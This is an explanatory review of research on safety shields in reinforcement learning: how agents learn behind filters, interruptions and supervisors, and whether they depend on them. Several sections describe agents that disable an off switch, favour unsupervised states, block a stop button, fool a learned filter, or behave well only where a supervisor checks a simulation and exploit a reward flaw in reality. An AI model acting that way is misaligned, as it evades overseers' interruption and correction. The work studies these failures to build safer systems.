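The first way is to treat the shield as part of the environment, so that the critic rates proposed actions. An accurate critic gives every proposal above the limit the same rating. The critic's slope there is zero, so the policy doesn't change. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

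The second way is to make the shield the last layer of the policy, so that the critic rates only executed actions. At a speed of 1, the slope of the reward is −1.2, which correctly indicates that the robot should slow down. But the algorithm multiplies this slope by the change in executed speed per unit change in proposed speed. Reducing a proposal from 5 to 4.9 still produces a speed of 1, so the multiplier is zero and the policy again does not change.

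When a robot has several controls, the multiplier is a matrix called the Jacobian. Suppose a policy proposes a forward speed of 5 and a sideways speed of 0.3, and the shield changes only the forward speed, to 1. The Jacobian is

[0 0]
[0 1]

The zero in the top left means that changing the proposed forward speed has no effect, while the 1 means that changing the sideways speed has its usual effect. The matrix is rank-deficient, with rank 1 instead of 2, so the algorithm can improve the sideways speed but gets no guidance about the forward one. If the shield were cutting both speeds to fixed limits, every entry would be zero.

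Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the shield belongs to the environment or to the policy, and that the two treatments produce identical updates for one family of algorithms with randomised policies. The updates differ for policies that choose a single action in each state. A learned critic always has some error, which may leave a slope above the limit where there should be none. The zeros in the Jacobian are exact regardless of the critic's accuracy.

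Their experiments support this. They tested the two treatments on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and managing a building's battery and heat pump. With TD3, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, treating the shield as part of the environment usually worked better, and several runs with the shield inside the policy failed to converge. The quadrotor policies learned to fly with the shield correcting them almost constantly, about 194 times per episode when it was part of the environment and 200 when it was inside the policy.

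### Adding a cost for corrections

The reward is the same for a proposal of 1.1 as for one of 5, so designers usually add a term that distinguishes them. If the shield is part of the environment, they subtract a penalty equal to a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the speed example, the penalty is 16w for proposing 5 and 0.01w for proposing 1.1, so the reward rises as the proposal gets closer to the limit.

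If the shield is inside the policy, a penalty in the reward can't repair the Jacobian, so designers have to add one directly to the policy's training objective. The simplest version penalises the squared distance at each step, but this penalty falls to zero at the edge of the safe range, so it can't move a proposal any further inside. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts total future penalties, which can also favour actions well inside the range. Both versions improved TD3's performance on all four tasks, and on each task at least one of them matched or beat the penalised environment version. They needed roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

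A better score did not always mean better proposed actions. When the shield was inside the policy and the simple penalty had a weight of 2, the quadrotor's score rose from −66 to −49, but interventions fell only from 200 to 193 per episode.

The next table shows the results of treating the shield as part of the environment and adding a penalty with a weight of 2. A2C is an algorithm with a randomised policy. Scores closer to zero are better.

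| Task | Algorithm | Interventions per episode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | TD3 | 0.01 → 0 | −11.5 → −45.5 |
| Pendulum | A2C | 170 → 39 | −177 → −156 |
| Quadrotor | TD3 | 194 → 46 | −49.4 → −42.8 |
| Quadrotor | A2C | 200 → 80 | −66.1 → −51.5 |
| Building energy | TD3 | 17 → 0 | −16.1 → −20.9 |
| Building energy | A2C | 17 → 2 | −14.1 → −13.4 |
| Obstacle course | TD3 | 84 → 97 | −34.2 → −48.1 |
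| Obstacle course | A2C | 57 → 100 | −19.5 → −56.1 |

The penalty reduced interventions on every task except the obstacle course, where it increased them and the score got worse. On this course, an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal, so the best safe route passed close to danger. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of weighing safety against performance in such a task. The counts don't measure how large the corrections were, and a penalty on squared distance can favour many small corrections over a few large ones. Still, a designer can't assume that adding a penalty will make the policy rely less on the shield.

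### A drone trained to need fewer corrections

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight, with a filter that changed each unsafe command as little as possible. They started every training episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. They penalized each correction by subtracting its squared size, multiplied by a weight α, from the reward. They varied the size of this penalty and then switched the filter off.

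In theory, any positive penalty weight should be enough. When a filter projects a command to the nearest safe one, the policy could have proposed that safe command itself and earned the same reward without the penalty. The best policy would therefore never need correcting. This reasoning doesn't cover the backup controller in the two-action example, which earned more than the policy could alone. It also assumes that training finds the best policy, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that in practice the result depends on α.

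The table shows how closely the drone followed its path, on a scale where 250 is perfect.

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policies trained with α = 0.1, 1 and 10 performed almost equally well with the filter on. When it was off, the first two could barely follow the path, while the third flew as well as before on average, though its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50. A developer who tested only with the filter on would choose α = 1, which scored highest, and would not see how badly that policy flew by itself. Raising α to 10 lowered the score with the filter on by less than 2%.

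The policy trained without a filter scored highest with the filter off, but this doesn't make it the safest, because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight and a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave it. During training, this policy broke the drone's limits on position, speed and tilt in 83% of steps, compared with about 0.2% for the policies trained behind the filter. Every policy broke the limits when tested with the filter off, though a larger α led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter on even after training with penalties.

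They also tested policies trained in simulation on a small real drone. Out of a maximum of 375, the policies trained with the filter scored between 306 and 316, one trained with only a fixed penalty for breaking the limits scored 312, and one trained with neither scored 264. An ordinary safety penalty was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement in these flights, but the policy trained with it broke the limits in 14% of its training steps, compared with 3% for the policy trained with the filter at α = 10.

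## Do learning algorithms ignore a shield, cooperate with it or avoid it?

A shield can change how much reward a policy earns, even when designers add no penalty for corrections. Some learning algorithms then change which situations the policy enters or which actions it proposes in them. Others learn the same policy they would have learned without a shield.

### A robot that stops going outside

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in. The robot earns nothing for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

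Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment. During an interruption, a robot follows a separate rule, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff, much as a shielded system follows its backup controller. They call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually learns a policy that would be optimal without further interruptions.

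An example from one of their proofs shows how a learner can fail this test. In state 1, an agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to state 2. In state 2 it can earn another 1, but an interruption forces an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, moving is better, because earning 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying in state 1 forever is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time in state 2, moving is worth at most 1.75, so a policy that maximises the reward it actually receives will stay in state 1, where interruptions never happen.

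Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms whose updates differ in one term, which determines whether they learn to avoid interruptions. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the reward to expect from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. After each step, they move the estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for taking action a′ in the next state s′. Q-learning sets a′ to the action with the highest estimate, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa sets a′ to the action the agent executes next, even if an interruption forced it. Frequent interruptions in a state therefore lower Sarsa's estimates for the actions that lead there, but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it draws a′ from its own policy instead.

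### Separating the policy from what the system executes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to a much wider range of shields. Researchers usually describe a learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and which assumes that the system executes whatever the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the policy is π, and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

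They also distinguish the virtual policy π, which proposes actions, from the empirical policy P_A(· | π, s), which describes the actions executed. For a mask, P_A is zero for forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who tests the policy in other situations, or inspects the activity inside its neural network, before letting it act.

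How an algorithm responds to the shield depends on the equation it solves. Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward. The shield affects those rewards, so the best-scoring policy is fully adapted to it.

Q-learning instead looks for estimates that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. P_A does not appear in this equation. Its solution is therefore the best policy for the same environment without a shield, even if the shield was on throughout training.

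Sarsa replaces the maximum with an average over next actions, which can come from either policy. Virtual Sarsa draws them from the virtual policy, so P_A again drops out and the result matches Q-learning's. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed actions, so its estimates reflect future interventions but not an intervention on the current action. Its equations sometimes have no solution, and then the algorithm has nothing to converge to.

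A policy can lose less reward to interventions by moving towards states with less supervision, for example by hiding from an overseer or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the pressure to learn this an adversarial state incentive. They call the pressure to learn to propose actions that trigger fewer corrections in the current state an adversarial policy incentive. The word "adversarial" can mislead, because proposing safe actions also triggers fewer corrections.

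| Objective | Example | Steers towards less supervised states | Shapes proposals to trigger fewer corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

### A supervisor that checks a simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation.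 If the simulated policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3.

Each of the four algorithms was trained 100 times, for ten million steps per run, and its runs all ended with the same policy. The last two columns of the table follow from those policies and the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Interventions per 100 episodes | Average reward |
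|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 90 | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 90 | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 10 | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 0 | 2.7 |

A policy that always chose reality and completed the task would earn an average reward of 1.8. Q-learning began close to this behaviour because of how it broke ties between equal estimates, then moved to a policy that earned far less. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which completes the task in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for a system that behaves well until it can safely stop.

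They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa "arguably the most preferable" because these agents keep getting caught, which makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the overseer. Someone reading the intervention log would get the opposite impression, since the only policy that succeeds in exploiting the flaw in reality has no interventions. But getting caught helps only if someone investigates and corrects the reward, and until then the system aborts nine times out of ten.

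All four policies propose the exploit in reality, and so would the best policy trained without a supervisor, so supervision did not make the proposals in reality any worse. Under evolution strategies, though, it made the same disposition harder to detect, because it changed the policy's behaviour in simulation, the only place the supervisor checked.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the first, the agent loses a point per step and earns 50 points for reaching a goal. The direct route crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruptions. In the second, a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal gives a small reward, but an agent that drinks it often moves at random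 afterwards. Langlois and Everitt shrank the second grid, replaced 90% of the agent's actions after it drank, and biased the replacements away from the goal.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch working but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions ignores both a supervisor's interruption and damage the agent does to itself. Virtual Sarsa's off-switch result is less certain, because individual runs switched back and forth between leaving the switch working and disabling it.

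Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy and still ignores interventions.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, explain how a robot could start disabling its stop button by accident. While exploring, the robot blocks the way to the button. Nobody can interrupt that trial, so it lasts longer and the robot collects more reward, and training reinforces the blocking. This can't happen to a policy that has stopped learning. In their grid world, a policy that finished training before anyone used the button never disabled it, even though interruptions reduced its total reward per trial from 9,967 to 5,655.

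### Where the predictions stop applying

The proof that Q-learning ignores a shield requires the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often. If a shield always blocks an action, the system never executes it, so the algorithm's estimate for that action stays at its starting value, as in the two-action example. The policy may or may not keep proposing the action. The usual remedy, choosing actions at random now and then, doesn't help because the shield still blocks that action when it is chosen.

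Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by sometimes letting the agent's own choice through during training. Under one schedule that satisfies their proof, on the nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability 1/√n and the system overrides it with probability 1 − 1/√n. If there are four actions and the agent tries one of them only when exploring, that action gets through with probability 1/(4n), which adds up to between three and four times on average in the first million visits. The total keeps growing with more visits, which is enough for the proof, but if the action were flying into a building, each of those times would be a real crash.

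The supervisor in Simulation-Oversight also let some exploits through. Because Q-learning acted at random 10% of the time in training, its policy avoided the exploit in about 7% of the supervisor's simulations, even when exploiting was its usual choice. In those cases the supervisor let it act in reality, where it could learn that exploiting earned a reward of 3. It could not have learned this if the supervisor had blocked every exploit.

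These results also assume that the algorithm records the executed action. If it records the proposed action instead, the shield becomes part of the environment, and choosing "fly north" near the building moves the drone west. Q-learning then finds the best policy for the shielded environment. In the two-state example, suppose interruptions override half of the agent's choices in state 2. Q-learning gives moving there a value of 2 and moves if it records executed actions, but gives it a value of at most 1.75 and stays where it is if it records proposed actions.

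Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if the proposed action were recorded. By the same reasoning, it would also learn to disable the off switch. A designer who can tell whether the whisky or the off switch changed an action could record the proposed action for the whisky and the executed action for the off switch. This is impossible if the shield's decision depends on what the policy would do in other states, as it does in Simulation-Oversight.

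The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate estimate for every state and action, not neural networks that share weights between states. They also don't cover policy-gradient algorithms, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether these can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, in a task with three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1. The system that modified the proposed actions favoured whichever ones the policy gave low probability. Q-learning always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies proposed the worst action 65% of the time and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals almost evenly between the best and middle actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest of all. Langlois and Everitt left its behaviour for future work. PPO is also a policy-gradient algorithm, so the table of objectives can't be used to predict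 what it will learn.

### Keeping the shield on permanently

If developers never plan to remove the shield, they may not mind a policy that takes it into account. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives the strongest argument for accepting such a policy. It considers a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if that action could take the system to a state where safety is no longer guaranteed.

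Its main theorem shows that training through a perfect filter never causes a safety failure, and that an algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this type also converges with the filter in place. It also shows that the best policy for the filtered environment, run through the same filter, gets as much reward in the long run as the best policy that is always safe.

The last part follows from two observations. A policy that proposes only safe actions passes through the filter unchanged, so the filtered environment offers at least as much reward as the best safe policy can earn. It can't offer more, because the system executes only safe actions, whatever a policy proposes. The first observation doesn't hold for an overcautious filter, which also changes some safe actions. The theorem also requires that training starts in a safe state and that the environment and filter stay the same over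 time.

Experiments with a simulated car supported the theorem. One filter checked each proposal by simulating whether the car could still stop, and it allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Another used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred without a filter. With either filter, the final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

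The theorem guarantees nothing about how the policy behaves without the shield. As in the two-action example, an unsafe proposal can earn the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, so a policy that always proposes hitting a building can be as optimal as one that never does.

*Turning Safety into Competence* proves a related result for two-player games and tests it on simulated four-legged robots. In the symmetric game, each robot races to its opponent's end of a small field, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. In the asymmetric game, one robot attacks and the other defends. The policies trained behind a filter won 76.5% of their symmetric games and 77.5% of their asymmetric ones, more than any of the eight alternatives. These were four policies trained for safety in other ways, each tested with and without the filter added at deployment.

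| Training method | Symmetric wins, without → with filter | Asymmetric wins, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode after a violation | 56.0% → 51.3% | 68.1% → 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% → 53.5% | 51.4% → 41.6% |
| Limit on violations during updates | 37.6% → 40.5% | 22.3% → 30.6% |
| Penalty that adjusts during training | 37.2% → 44.6% | 63.0% → 49.5% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter raised the share of games without a violation by 3 to 22 percentage points for all four policies and changed their win rates by less than 8 points. In the asymmetric game, three of the four won clearly less often with the filter. The researchers explain that these policies repeatedly proposed unsafe actions in some states, so the filter kept interrupting their play, whereas a policy trained with the filter "learns to cooperate" with it.

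The win rates fit this explanation but are indirect evidence for it. A count of interventions would be needed to show how often each policy relied on the filter. The researchers also saw feints and sudden stops appear earlier in training with the filter, which they attribute to the filter braking or steadying the robot near danger. A policy could therefore learn to start a risky manoeuvre and rely on the filter to brake, which would work well with the filter on but would be a bad disposition without it.

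In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained its policy with PPO, recording the proposed actions, and put no safety term in the reward. In a simulated task that required walking while staying out of a protected region, the robot was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. After a push too strong to recover from safely, the filtered robot gave up its balance and fell away from the region. Because the filter was a trained neural network, Zhang and colleagues caution that the theorem, which assumes a perfect filter, does not guarantee the deployed robot's safety.

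When interventions reduce a policy's reward, the policy can learn either to cooperate with the filter or to evade it. It can avoid corrections by proposing safe actions or, if the filter is imperfect, by finding unsafe actions that the filter misses. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

### After the shield returns control

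Many shields take over only for a short time. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a drone's policy regains control. The simulated drone had to reach a destination among ten moving aircraft, with incomplete information about their positions. Its policy had a memory, a set of numbers it updated at every step to keep track of what it had seen. During an interruption, the memory kept updating on the results of manoeuvres the policy had not chosen.

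Conrad and colleagues ran the same flights with and without interruptions, leaving out cases where the drone crashed during an interruption or within 15 steps afterwards. One test used a single interruption of 20 steps, or two seconds. In 48% of all pairs of flights, the uninterrupted flight succeeded and the interrupted one failed. This happened in about 30% of pairs when the 20 steps were split into four interruptions of five steps each, so longer interruptions did more harm for the same total time.

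Some of this harm occurred because the drone was in a different place when it regained control. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers took the memory from an interrupted flight and inserted it into the matching uninterrupted flight, leaving the drone's position unchanged. Collisions after that point rose by 4.6%. So an intervention may make a policy with memory propose worse actions afterward, even if its weights are fixed. Erasing the memory when the drone regained control made collisions more frequent, because it also removed useful information.

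Telling the policy about the interruptions worked better. The researchers trained three new designs that received their own last proposal and a signal showing whether a supervisor had overridden it. In the main comparison, 4% to 6% of all pairs had a collision only in the interrupted flight after control was returned, down from 15%. In 7% to 14% of pairs, only the interrupted flight failed to reach its destination, down from 23%. Without interruptions, the new policies flew at least about as well as the original.

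Training used PPO but skipped the direct policy update on any step that a supervisor controlled, because the policy's own proposal had not produced the reward. The policy therefore learned to recover from interventions but did not learn whether its overridden proposals had been dangerous.

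## How do agents trained behind a shield behave once it is removed?

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether trained policies depended on the shield by running them with it on and then off.

A good shield can improve the results of any policy, including one trained without it, so a drop in performance when the shield is removed doesn't prove that training behind it did any harm. Researchers therefore also need to test a policy trained without a shield, both with the shield and without it.

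### Two-player Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports all four tests for a two-player version of Snake. Each snake moves through a maze and chooses a corridor at every crossing. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first, or by cutting its opponent off and making it crash. The shield calculates how likely each corridor is to lead to a collision within a set number of steps and masks the riskiest corridors.

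The agent learned by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network. It received 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent, which meant getting dangerously close.

The researchers trained four versions of the agent for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield, and one had a strict shield that blocked any corridor with more than a 1% risk of collision. The other two had "informed" shields, which also recorded a reward of −100 for every blocked corridor. One informed shield used the same 1% threshold, while the other blocked only corridors with a risk above 50%. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

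| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, each of the four agents won at least 906 games and lost only when the opponent ate its apples first. When the shield was removed, the agent trained behind the plain shield won 172 fewer games than the one trained without a shield.

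Chance in the games can't explain a gap of 17 percentage points, because the standard error of each win rate is at most 1.6 points. Chance in training is harder to rule out, since the results cover only one trained agent per method. A second experiment on another map offers some support for the finding. Its rewards favoured eating apples and gave nothing for cutting off the opponent, so the agent kept its distance. When the researchers tested both versions without a shield at regular points in training, the one trained without a shield again earned more reward and collided less often.

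The penalties for blocked corridors recovered at most 78 of the 172 lost wins. The researchers suggest the penalty came too early to recover more. A snake trained without a shield loses 100 when it crashes, soon after its mistake. The informed shield penalised a choice that might lead to a crash several steps later, which makes the connection harder to learn.

The penalty also did not depend on the size of the risk. Under the strict threshold, a corridor with a 2% chance of collision carried the same penalty of 100 as one where collision was certain. An agent learning by trial and error would have received an average penalty of about 2 for the first corridor. But the agent trained with the permissive shield, which penalised only serious risks and let the snake experience the smaller ones, did no better, so neither explanation is certain.

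### Docking a spacecraft

Hamilton and colleagues ran a much larger study because they distrusted earlier comparisons. When they tried to replicate some of these, they found that researchers had sometimes given easier starting positions only to the shielded agents, or tuned only the new method's settings. Once Hamilton's team corrected such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

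In one study, researchers trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, shield and training method. The three tasks were balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit tightens as it approaches, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. Every agent attempted its task 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

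The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with PPO, the on-policy algorithm. The shield simulated whether a backup controller could still keep the craft safe, and handed control to that backup if not.

| Training | Success, shield on → off | Steps over the speed limit per attempt, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 73% → 27% | 144 |
| No shield, penalty for speeding | 91% → 93% | 1 |
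| Shield | 92% → 34% | 148 |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 73% → 46% | 148 |
| Shield, executed action recorded | 2% → 0% | 90 |

Training behind the shield did not produce a worse disposition than ordinary training with the same reward. With the shield off, agents trained behind it without a penalty did slightly better than agents trained with neither a shield nor a penalty, and both groups sped for most or much of each attempt. The shielded agents clearly depended on the shield, as their success rate fell by 58 percentage points when it was off. But the unshielded agents also did 46 points worse without the shield than with it, although they had never used it in training.

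Agents trained with a penalty for speeding instead of a shield succeeded 93% of the time on their own and exceeded the limit for about one step per attempt. Hamilton and colleagues found this the most reliable way to train an agent that would later run without a shield, but the agents have to break the limit during training to learn from the penalty.

In Snake, by contrast, the ordinary reward already included a large penalty for losing, so the agent trained without a shield learned to avoid collisions, while the agent trained behind the shield did not.

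### Why a penalty worked in one task and failed in another

Penalising agents for shield interventions raised their success rate in two-dimensional docking without the shield only from 34% to 46%, and it did not reduce speeding. The penalty was 0.001 per step, compared with at least 0.1 per step for speeding. With the shield on, the penalised agents still triggered about 108 interventions per attempt, but they lost only 0.11 in reward for these in total, while a successful docking earned them 1. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for future work, but the drone trained by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew well without its filter only when the penalty was large enough.

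In three dimensions, the agents trained with the same type of shield and penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the shield on and 92% with it off. The shield intervened only once in 1,000 attempts.

This may be because the three-dimensional shield was less effective. Agents trained behind it without a penalty averaged a reward of −33 with the shield on. A crash reduced the reward by only 1 and an intervention by 0.001, so they must have lost most of this by speeding. Agents trained with penalties would have received the larger penalty for each step they spent speeding, which gave them a strong reason to slow down. If so, the agents learned more behind a shield that often failed to stop them than behind one that worked reliably.

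In the pendulum task, an agent can learn safe behaviour without ever failing. The reward was highest when the pendulum was upright and nearly still, which also kept it well within the safety limit. After training with PPO behind the shield, with or without a penalty, the agents never triggered an intervention and did equally well without the shield.

In the one exception, PPO agents that recorded the executed action kept the pendulum within its limit for all 200 steps with the shield on, but for an average of only 65 with it off. The same recording method worked with SAC, an off-policy algorithm. This fits the concern that on-policy algorithms go wrong when their data records the shield's choices as the agent's own.

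### How much depends on chance, algorithm and type of shield?

Even within one group of ten agents, some depended on the shield and others did not. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the random choices in training. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a shield always creates a risk of dependence, but chance determines whether a particular agent develops it. A developer who trains one agent and finds no dependence therefore can't assume that the next agent won't develop it.

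For each of four types of shield, Hamilton and colleagues trained a new comparison group of ten agents with no shield or penalty. These four groups should have differed only by chance when tested without a shield, but their success rates in two-dimensional docking ranged from 20% to 47%. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two training methods is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

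The four types were explicit and implicit versions of simplex shields, which switch to a backup controller, and of projection filters. The explicit versions check the craft against a safe region defined in advance, while the implicit versions simulate what the backup could do. The next table gives PPO's success rates in two-dimensional docking.

| Shield | No penalty, on → off | Penalty for interventions, on → off |
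|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% |
| Implicit simplex | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% |
| Explicit projection | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% |
| Implicit projection | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit simplex shield. They explain that a simplex shield waits until the last moment to intervene, so the agent gathers more varied experience, while a projection filter keeps steering the agent away from the edge of the safe region.

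Success rates alone make some of these agents look safer than they were. Agents trained behind the explicit simplex shield without a penalty docked 83% of the time once the shield was removed, but they exceeded the speed limit in about two thirds of their steps. Those trained behind the same shield with a penalty exceeded the limit for about one step per attempt. Agents trained behind the explicit projection filter with a penalty docked 80% of the time without the filter, but they exceeded the limit for 153 steps per attempt. Any measure of shield dependence should therefore count safety violations as well as successes.

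The rewards also suggest that three of these four shields, even while active, let agents trained without a penalty exceed the speed limit. The implicit simplex shield was the exception, so it is the clearest test of what happens when an effective shield is removed.

Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC, but SAC rarely learned to dock, probably because the rewards had been designed for PPO. An agent that usually fails with the shield on can't fail much more often with it off, so the small drops in SAC's success rates are weak evidence about dependence. SAC's speeding is more informative. Agents trained behind the implicit simplex shield without a penalty exceeded the speed limit for 357 steps per attempt once the shield was off.

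### Turning the shield off gradually

In both studies discussed so far, the agents had stopped learning when they ran without the shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) let agents keep learning after the shield was removed.

The experiments used six grid-based tasks in which the agent had incomplete information about its surroundings. In one, a rover had to cross the grid without running out of energy, with only noisy readings of its position and battery. In another, the agent had to find its way through a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it had started. The shield masked actions that could lead to a violation and kept the agent out of dead ends, places from which it could no longer be sure of reaching its goal safely.

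Carr and colleagues trained agents with the policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes under four conditions. Some agents never had a shield, and some kept it throughout. Others trained behind it for 1,000 episodes, after which the researchers removed it either all at once or gradually, by lowering the probability p of applying it from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

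| Arrangement | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

Relative to 5,000 episodes, the rate of violations after training was about 20% with no shield, 10% (502 violations) when the shield was switched off suddenly, and 0.1% (5 violations) when it was switched off gradually. Both switch-off groups trained identically for the first 1,000 episodes, so the difference between them must come mainly from what they experienced afterwards.

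A small reduction in p can make an agent much more likely to experience the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes ten unsafe proposals in an episode, and the shield blocks each one independently with probability p. The chance that at least one gets through is about 10% at p = 0.99 and 65% at p = 0.9. The agent can therefore learn from some of its unsafe choices while the shield still blocks most of them. If it learns quickly enough to make fewer unsafe proposals, p can keep falling without causing many more violations.

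Carr and colleagues don't explain in detail why so few violations were enough. The agents may have already known a good route to the goal and had little reason to leave it. A run of large penalties after a sudden switch-off might instead have disrupted what they had learned.

The averages may also hide large differences between tasks. An average of 502 violations could mean that the agent failed moderately often in all six tasks, or that it failed in 60% of episodes in one task and never in the other five.

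Switching a shield off gradually still requires some violations, which may be unacceptable on a physical machine. If a single violation could kill someone, 27 in training would be far too many. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is too cautious and when entering a forbidden state is "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

### Why shielded training looked worse in one study and better in another

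In Snake, the agent trained behind a shield did worse without it than an agent that had never had one. In Carr and colleagues' tasks, the agents that started behind a shield ended up safer, even when it was switched off suddenly. Two differences between the studies probably explain most of the contrast in results.

The first is how easily an agent could learn without a shield. In Snake, apples gave the agent frequent rewards, and the version trained without a shield won 87% of its games. In many of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the agent received a positive reward only when it reached the goal, which rarely happened by chance. In *Evade*, where the agent had to escape a faster robot, random choices led to the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. In the maze, an agent making random choices hit a trap after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not hit a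 trap, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps.

The shield thus helped the agents find rewards as well as avoid accidents. Carr and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among three regions: a dead end, one that always leads to the goal, and one with a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters the second region only a third of the time, and it may need many episodes to learn why the others are bad. A shield that blocks the other two regions sends the agent to the second every time. The Snake shield didn't guide the agent in this way because it only prevented collisions.

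Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When the researchers gave the agents full information about their surroundings, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. The shield therefore helped most where the agent had trouble learning the task on its own.

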